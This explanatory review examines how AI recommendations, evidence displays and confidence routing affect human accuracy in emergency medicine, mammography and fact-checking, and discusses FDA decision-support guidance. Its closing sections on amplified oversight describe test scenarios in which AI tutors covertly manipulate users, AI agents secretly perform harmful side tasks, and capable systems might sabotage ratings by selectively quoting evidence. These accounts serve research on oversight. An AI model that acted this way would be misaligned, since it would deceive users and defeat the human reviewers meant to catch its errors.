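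Three cases had no AI. In another three, a display collected the vital signs and injuries as the report mentioned them and pointed out abnormal values. In the remaining six, the display also gave risk estimates and a recommendation on each treatment once the report had ended. The researchers simulated the AI and made three of its 12 recommendations wrong.

Participants were significantly more likely to decide correctly when given both information and recommendations than with no AI (odds ratio 1.80, p = 0.01). Accuracy with information alone did not differ significantly from accuracy in either of those conditions. No condition made people slower.

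Mastrianni and colleagues suggest that the recommendations helped by making people reconsider their first answers, but the published counts indicate that this can explain only part of the gain. Participants changed 15 wrong answers to right ones after a correct recommendation, and two right answers to wrong ones after an incorrect one. The net gain from these changes was at most 13 of 408 decisions, or about three percentage points, whereas accuracy was roughly nine points higher than without AI.

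Much of the advantage also existed before the recommendations appeared. The displays were identical while the report was playing, but of the final answers that participants chose during that time, 64% were right in the recommendation cases, compared with 55% with information alone. The 64% leaves out a few wrong answers that people later corrected, but including them would not close the gap. Chance or easier cases probably explain some of the difference.

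More encouragingly, participants seem to have been somewhat selective in following the recommendations, though the numbers are small. They corrected 23% of their wrong answers (15 of 66) when they then saw a correct recommendation, and abandoned 6% of their right answers (two of 31) when they then saw an incorrect one.

Participants preferred information with recommendations to no AI (p = 0.049), and they rated both displays as more effective than none. Eighteen said they had considered the recommendations, and 12 said they had ignored them, some because nobody had told them how the system was trained. Several worried that going against a recommendation could cause legal trouble or distrust within the team. If they are right, even a recommendation that a doctor thinks is wrong makes the doctor less free to decide.

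### One recommendation or a list

American law treats some of these displays differently. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued in January, explains when software for health professionals is not legally a medical device and so is not subject to the FDA's device rules. The guidance is not binding, but it gives the agency's interpretation of the statute.

Software can qualify for the exemption if it offers a list of options, even a ranked one, but normally can't if it gives one specific diagnosis or treatment, because the FDA considers that this directs the professional's judgement instead of supporting it. Under the new guidance, however, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other conditions. One example is software that recommends a particular antibiotic based on a patient's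 symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.

*5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Covington, points out that the FDA has not changed its interpretation of the statute and has only decided not to enforce it in these cases. The FDA also has not defined how a developer should judge whether a single recommendation is "clinically appropriate".

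The other conditions exclude most of the systems described here. Software that analyses medical images is still regulated as a device, even if it only marks a mammogram and gives no diagnosis. The exemption also requires that professionals be able to review the basis for a recommendation themselves. The FDA thinks they are unlikely to have time for this in urgent decisions, so the emergency display would not qualify either, with or without the recommendation.

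The FDA recommends that developers meet this requirement by describing the data behind the software and the results of the studies that validated it. This description can include the model's accuracy, but it may appear in the labelling and need not be on the screen during a decision. The software's output should also mention missing information about the patient, such as a test result, which is closer to a warning about the individual case.

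The FDA's distinction between one option and several is reasonable if a list makes professionals compare alternatives. But a hurried doctor can treat the first item in a ranked list as a single recommendation. None of the medical experiments here compared a single recommendation with a list, so they can't show whether the FDA's distinction is useful.

### Does expertise weaken the pull of a label?

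Several results suggest that experts resist a model's advice. The MASAI radiologists declined to recall most of the women the AI had flagged as highest risk, and the radiologists reading chest X-rays gave the AI too little weight. The veterinary radiologists who read images before seeing the AI's output changed almost nothing after seeing it, and trained tutors rejected more correct labels than novices did.

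By contrast, Jabbour and colleagues found that a biased model lowered hospital clinicians' accuracy well below their unaided level. These clinicians were not specialists in reading X-rays. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists with different levels of experience mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI. When the rating was right, the inexperienced, moderately experienced and very experienced groups all chose the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, their accuracy was 20%, 25% and 45% respectively, so experience gave only partial protection.

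Doctors may be more influenced by an AI as they gain experience with it. In MASAI, radiologists using the AI found 20% more cancers than those without it in the first 80,000 women, and 29% more over the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists came to trust the system as they learned which of the women they recalled had cancer, though the rise could also be due to chance. Less experienced doctors may defer to an AI for another reason. A surgical resident in the emergency experiment said that "we quickly start to anchor on the AI unconsciously", and thought a junior doctor might be afraid to contradict it.

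Timing may explain part of what looks like expert resistance. Like those veterinary radiologists, most of the emergency staff had chosen an answer before any recommendation appeared. Timing can't explain all of it, because the MASAI radiologists saw the risk score from the start and still overruled it. They also had an advantage over most participants in experiments, because they were deciding about real patients and learned afterwards which of the women they had recalled had cancer.

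## Checking the facts in AI answers: evidence without a verdict

The MASAI trial used an AI's risk score to decide which mammograms a second radiologist would read. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) used an AI's confidence to decide which cases people would judge at all, then compared ways of helping those raters check facts in a chatbot's answers. Search results and quotations, shown without the AI's own verdict, helped most.

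The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, study the task because developers train AI models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers. If raters can't spot a false statement, training may reward a model for statements that only look right.

### The AI checker and the human raters

The test set had 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini, Google's chatbot, gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. A typical one, from an answer about green lakes, is "These elements act as fertilizers for algae," where the elements are phosphorus and nitrogen. Three trained fact-checkers had judged each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and their majority verdict counted as the right answer.

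The AI checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained on human demonstrations. It split the sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained whether they supported each claim, and judged each claim and the whole sentence. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of the remaining runs with that verdict. For example, if the verdict was "accurate" in 20 of 33 remaining runs, the checker's confidence was 0.61.

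The AI was right about 87.7% of the sentences. The 475 raters, recruited through Prolific and free to search the web, were right 75.1% of the time individually. A majority vote of the five or six people who rated each sentence was right 80.6% of the time. (An appendix gives 84.7% for the same vote, which is still below the AI.)

### Sending people only the doubtful sentences

The AI's confidence was a fairly good guide to its accuracy. On the 280 sentences where confidence was 0.62 or lower, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, while the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time (p = 0.006). Jain and colleagues therefore kept the AI's verdict wherever its confidence was above 0.62 and used the people's verdict on the rest. The 280 sentences are 14.6% of the total, so if h is people's accuracy on them,

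total accuracy = 87.7% + 14.6% × (h − 60.5%)

With h at 71.3%, the total is 89.3%, which matches the published figure. This is significantly better than the AI alone (p = 0.012). The figure may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the cut-off on the same sentences they used to measure the result. But a range of cut-offs below 0.74 also beat the AI alone, so the gain doesn't depend on one particular cut-off.

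The 2024 meta-analysis found that people and AI together tend to do better than either alone when the people are better judges than the AI. Here the AI was better overall, but sorting by confidence identified the cases where it wasn't.

By this formula, the total would be only 93.5% even if people judged all 280 sentences correctly. The AI made about 236 mistakes, and about 125 of them were on sentences that no person would review under this rule, because the AI's confidence was above the cut-off.

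### From search results to a complete verdict

In a second wave, the researchers compared ten groups, averaging 72 people each. One group had no AI help, and the other nine saw different parts of the AI's output. These parts can be ordered by how much of the AI's judgement they disclose:

- Search results are the AI's queries and the pages they returned, with short extracts.
- Evidence is the list of quotations the AI selected, copied word for word and linked to their sources. It always came with the search results.
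- Reasoning lists the claims in the sentence and explains how the evidence bears on each.
- Judgements are the AI's verdict on each claim, if the reasoning is also shown, and on the whole sentence.
- Confidence appears as a word and a percentage, such as "low (65%)".

Six of the nine forms combined reasoning, judgements and confidence in different ways. The last, which the researchers call debate, showed two complete outputs arguing for opposite verdicts. Some groups saw the overall verdict without any evidence, which is the same as a predicted label, so the forms are not quite a sequence in which each adds to the one before.

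The table gives individual raters' accuracy on the 280 doubtful sentences. Figures marked ≈ are estimates from the published averages and regression results.

| Shown to raters | Accuracy, AI right | Accuracy, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | ≈71% | ≈65% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence and reasoning, no verdict | ≈78–84% | ≈53–57% |
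| Overall verdict alone | ≈78–84% | ≈53–57% |
| Overall verdict and confidence | ≈78% | ≈53% |
| Evidence, reasoning and judgements | 86% | ≈45% |
| Evidence, reasoning, judgements and confidence | 84% | ≈46% |
| Debate | ≈69% | ≈58% |

Evidence with search results was the only form that significantly raised accuracy over all 280 sentences, from 67.3% to 73.3% (p = 0.023). It helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when the AI was wrong. Reasoning and judgements together helped more than evidence did when the AI was right, raising accuracy by about 15 points, but they lowered accuracy by about 16 points when the AI was wrong.

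Jain and colleagues count over-reliance only where people with help do worse than people without it. By this standard, three forms caused significant over-reliance: the two that combined reasoning with judgements (p < 0.001 for each) and the overall verdict with confidence (p = 0.042).

Neither the overall verdict alone nor the displays with reasoning but no verdict caused statistically significant harm, but that doesn't show they are safe. Jain and colleagues report a single range for all of these displays, in which the odds of a correct answer fell by an estimated 16% to 29%. The estimated fall for the verdict with confidence was 30%. The difference between harmful and harmless displays may therefore be much smaller than one would conclude from the p-values.

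Debate and search results alone made no significant difference, either when the AI was right or when it was wrong. Raters may have ignored them. The debate display had twice as much text as the next longest, and nobody had trained the AI to argue both sides.

### When is the complete output worth showing?

Adding the AI's reasoning and judgements to the evidence made people 6.7 points more accurate than evidence alone when the AI was right, and about 19 points less accurate when it was wrong. By the threshold formula used earlier for early and late labels, the two approaches break even when the AI's accuracy is 19/(6.7 + 19), or roughly 74%. Evidence alone is better below that level, and the AI's accuracy on these sentences was well below it.

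Once the AI is right more than about 74% of the time, people do better with its complete output than with evidence alone. But if raters kept accepting right and wrong verdicts at the same rates, they would do worse than the AI itself once its accuracy passed about 76%, and would hardly be needed. The complete output would therefore be the best choice only between 74% and 76%. These figures are rough, but they explain why the best help depends on which cases people receive, since on doubtful cases the AI's conclusion is the part of its output most likely to be wrong.

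The AI can also find the right page but draw the wrong conclusion from it. A rater who sees only the quotation can still draw the right one. Jain and colleagues point out that they sorted sentences by whether the final verdict was right and did not check the evidence separately, so some of the evidence behind wrong verdicts may have been good.

The quotations used as evidence may have favoured the AI's final verdict, because they came from a run that had reached it. But accuracy didn't fall when the verdict was wrong, as it should have if the quotations had misled people much.

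A quotation needs no key to show which answer it supports, unlike the unsigned highlights in the 2020 hotel experiment. For example, anyone can compare a figure for the vitamin C content of strawberries with a quoted sentence about it.

### How strong is the case for evidence alone?

The statistical evidence for the benefit is weaker than the evidence for the harm. The researchers compared nine forms of help with no help. Even if none of them had any effect, there would be about a 19% chance of at least one p-value of 0.023 or lower, assuming the comparisons were independent.

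They also repeated three of the conditions with a bonus equal to the hourly rate for people who got at least 80% of their ratings right. Raters with evidence scored 72.4% and raters without help 68.9%, a difference in the same direction as before but not significant. When the AI was wrong, people shown its reasoning and judgements again did much worse than unaided people (p < 0.001). Since this happened even with the prospect of double pay, carelessness is unlikely to be the main reason they followed wrong verdicts.

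Every form of help, including evidence, made people slower. Search results alone took the longest and didn't improve accuracy, so the extra time can't by itself explain why evidence helped.

Jain and colleagues cite some support from an earlier fact-checking experiment by Si and others, in which showing people retrieved passages also avoided over-reliance.

### The arithmetic behind 91.3%

The second wave had too few ratings per sentence for a useful majority vote, so the researchers collected more from 264 people who saw search results and evidence. On the 280 doubtful sentences, these people were right 75.1% of the time individually and 84.5% by majority vote. The majority vote, combined with the AI's verdicts on the other sentences, brought total accuracy to 91.3%.

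We can check this with the formula. The total is 3.6 points above the AI's 87.7%, and dividing that gain by 14.6% gives 24.7 points. Added to 60.5%, this means people's accuracy on the 280 sentences should be 85.2%. The reported 84.5% would give a total of 91.2% instead of 91.3%, a difference that rounding can explain.

The AI alone misjudged about 236 sentences. Sending the doubtful sentences to unaided people reduced this to about 205, and sending them to people with evidence reduced it to about 167. This is complementary performance on a task where the AI is clearly the better judge, but it required several raters for each doubtful sentence. With one rater per sentence, at 75.1% accuracy, overall accuracy would be 89.8%.

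The rise from 89.3% to 91.3% probably overstates what evidence contributes. It depends on majority votes, which were right 71.3% of the time without help and 84.5% with evidence, a difference of 13 points. In the second wave, where the groups worked at the same time, evidence raised individual accuracy by only six points. Voting can magnify a small difference between individuals, but Jain and colleagues accept that practice may also have helped, since the last group was open to everyone who had taken part before.

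### What happened as raters gained practice

A third wave, from the same pool of raters, suggests that practice mattered a good deal. Without help, individuals were right about 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1% in the first wave. On the doubtful sentences they were right 74.1% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the unaided group in the second wave. Their accuracy on these sentences was also slightly higher than that of second-wave raters who had evidence.

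| Verdict used on the doubtful sentences | Total accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI's own | 87.7% |
| Practised raters, no help | 90.3% |
| Practised raters, evidence | 90.5% |
| Practised raters, reasoning and judgements | 89.3% |
| Practised raters, reasoning, judgements and confidence | 88.9% |

Sending doubtful sentences to people still worked, but showing them evidence no longer helped measurably. Showing people the complete output, including confidence, lowered individual accuracy on those sentences from 74.1% to 70.0% (p = 0.004). Jain and colleagues write that "leading forms of assistance" became harmful, but the version without confidence was not significantly worse than no help.

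The waves can't show why the benefit disappeared. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, offer a useful way to separate the possibilities. They reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic help and found that only 51 dealt with the fact that people change as they use it. For any point in a trial, they define three effects besides the overall one:

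- The immediate effect compares people who receive help for the first time at that point with people who have never had it.
- The habituation effect compares people who have had help all along with people who have just received it.
- The skilling effect compares people who have just lost the help with people who never had it.

The overall effect is the immediate effect plus the habituation effect. If the help stops working, either people new to the help no longer benefit from it, perhaps because they have learned from experience to do the task well alone, or regular users have started to use it badly, for instance by skimming the quotations.

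Jain and colleagues favour the first explanation, that better raters need less help. A third possible explanation is that many people in the third wave's unaided group had used the evidence display before and learned from it how to check a claim. In that case the evidence was still useful, but it had also helped the comparison group. People who returned may also have been better raters from the start.

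To tell these apart, Wang and Baiocchi propose giving some people help throughout, some no help, some help only in the later part and some help only in the earlier part. For fact-checking, the group that loses its help would be the most informative. If its members still did better than people who had never seen the evidence, an employer could use the display as training and then remove it.

### Two likely answers instead of evidence

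Rishub Jain also directed a later study of other tasks, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026). It covered reading comprehension, science questions, logic puzzles, factual research and spotting deceptive AI assistants. The AI, GPT-5-mini, was right on 68.9% of the test items, and a majority vote of lay people was right on 49.9%.

Choosing between the two by confidence raised accuracy only to 69.3%. People were right and the AI wrong on just 8.9% of the items, and confidence was a poor indicator of which items those were. The study was also far too small to establish a gain of 0.4 points. The task closest to Jain and colleagues' was FACTS Search, which asks factual questions that people can research online. The gain on that task was 1.6 points, the same as in the Gemini experiment, but that is only about three of 180 questions.

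Xu and colleagues then chose items on which the AI was least confident and showed people its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On the 122 test items, individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without help | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| Accuracy with two answers | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Adopted an AI suggestion | 77.0% | 61.0% |

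The gain was significant only when the AI was right. Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance, because people adopted the AI's suggestion in 61.0% of cases even when the AI was wrong. It would not count as over-reliance under the definition in the Gemini experiment, because people shown two answers did no worse than people without help on the items the AI got wrong, and if anything did slightly better.

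The 61.0% also needs careful reading, because people who adopted a suggestion when the AI was wrong were still right 22.0% of the time. They could pick the second suggestion, which was sometimes correct when the AI's main answer was not. The items were hard, and people who rejected the suggestions were right only 28.9% of the time.

Two suggestions therefore did less harm than a complete verdict did in the Gemini experiment, but they did little to help people catch mistakes. People tended to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right. The study had no evidence-only display, so it can't show whether quotations would have worked better.

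When an AI prepares the material for a human judge, it can leave out the question that matters, as happened with another method in the same study. The AI broke each item into smaller questions, answered those it was sure of, and asked people for help with the rest. This seemed to help with factual research, where people answered separate questions and the AI combined their answers, but it produced no correct answers on the deception tasks. In one conversation, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link while discussing gardening. The method turned this conversation into ten questions about weeds, ground cover and cats, with none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

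### Evidence next to a verdict

In the Gemini experiment, evidence worked best without a verdict. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) examined how people use evidence when the verdict is always on the screen. The 208 participants each saw eight claims from fact-checking websites, with an AI's verdict of true or false and its certainty as a percentage. Participants could click to open two documents containing the evidence. One group read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third had no real explanation.

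Participants chose between using the AI's prediction and doing more research. They used the prediction in 73.4% of cases when it was right and 35.7% when it was wrong. This gap is much wider than in most of the experiments with labels and highlights. The type of explanation made no significant difference.

| Explanation | Used right predictions | Used wrong predictions | Opened every document |
|---|---|---|---|
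| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

These results support evidence-only display in one respect, because people who had explanations opened the documents less often, presumably because the explanations seemed to make reading them unnecessary. This could help explain why adding reasoning and judgements to the evidence did so much harm in the Gemini experiment. If raters stop reading the quotations once they have the AI's summary, they can no longer use the evidence to correct a wrong verdict.

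The two studies disagree about over-reliance. In Warren's study, when people had explanations, fewer of them read all the evidence, but they did not use significantly more of the wrong predictions. Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations need not cause over-reliance when people can easily check the evidence. The tasks may account for some of the difference. Warren's participants could ask for more research if they doubted a verdict, without saying whether the claim was true. That is easier than finding an answer, which the Gemini raters had to do.

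Nobody in this study saw a verdict without access to evidence, or evidence without a verdict, so it can't measure what either contributes, but an early trial with a handful of people gives a hint. When asked to decide whether each claim was true, they tended to read the evidence and ignore the AI. To make people pay attention to the system, the researchers then asked whether to use the AI's prediction instead, and added a time limit. Even then, participants said they had used the evidence in 67.8% of their decisions, more than any other source of information.

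Easy access probably mattered. In earlier work that Warren and colleagues cite, people opened links to outside sources only 10% to 28% of the time. Here the documents opened on the same screen, and all but three of the 208 participants looked at them at least once.

Even without the AI's conclusion, evidence can mislead people if a quotation merely sounds authoritative. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and some participants tried to guess how reliable a document was from its style. Several trusted documents more if they contained statistics, although the screen didn't show where the numbers came from.

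The certainty figure had a clearer effect. People used 62.6% of predictions with high certainty and 46.5% of those with low certainty, although the researchers had balanced the claims so that both kinds were right equally often.

### Supervising an AI that is usually right

Jain and colleagues see their experiment as a small case of amplified oversight, the use of AI to help people supervise AI systems that may be more accurate than they are. Such a supervisor's disagreement with the AI is weak evidence that the AI is wrong. On the sentences where the Gemini checker was confident, it was right about 92% of the time, and the people's majority vote was right about 82% of the time. If the checker's mistakes and the people's were unrelated, the people would have been right in only a little over a quarter of the disagreements. A supervisor would therefore make the results worse by always overruling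 the AI, and would contribute nothing by always deferring to it.

Sending people only the cases where the AI is unsure avoids this problem, but it works only if the AI tends to be less confident when it is wrong. In the study by Xu and colleagues, confidence was no better than chance at separating right from wrong answers on the three deception tasks. One of these tasks used records of AI agents that had done an assigned job and, in some cases, secretly carried out a second, harmful one. The AI judge was wrong about roughly 40% of these records and was usually confident. Sending reviewers only the low-confidence cases would have kept most of its mistakes from them, on the kind of task where developers most need human review.

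In conversations with a tutor that had a hidden aim, people were better at spotting social manipulation, such as steering the user into finding a researcher's email address, while the AI was better at spotting technical threats, such as suspicious links. Xu and colleagues suggest sending cases to people or the AI according to the kind of threat. They noticed this pattern only after the fact, in a small number of conversations, so it needs a new test.

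Showing only evidence also depends on the system it is meant to check. The software guaranteed that each quotation matched its web page, but the AI chose which quotations to show. Jain and colleagues worry that more capable systems might sabotage the rating process, and a system could mislead a rater with genuine quotations by leaving out contrary evidence. Raters in this experiment could run their own searches, which gives some protection if they do so.

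Measuring whether a display helps also gets harder as AI improves. The researchers could tell that evidence helped because trained fact-checkers had already settled which sentences were accurate. Once an AI's verdicts are as good as the best available experts', researchers can't tell from a disagreement which one is wrong, and they would need another way to establish the right answer.
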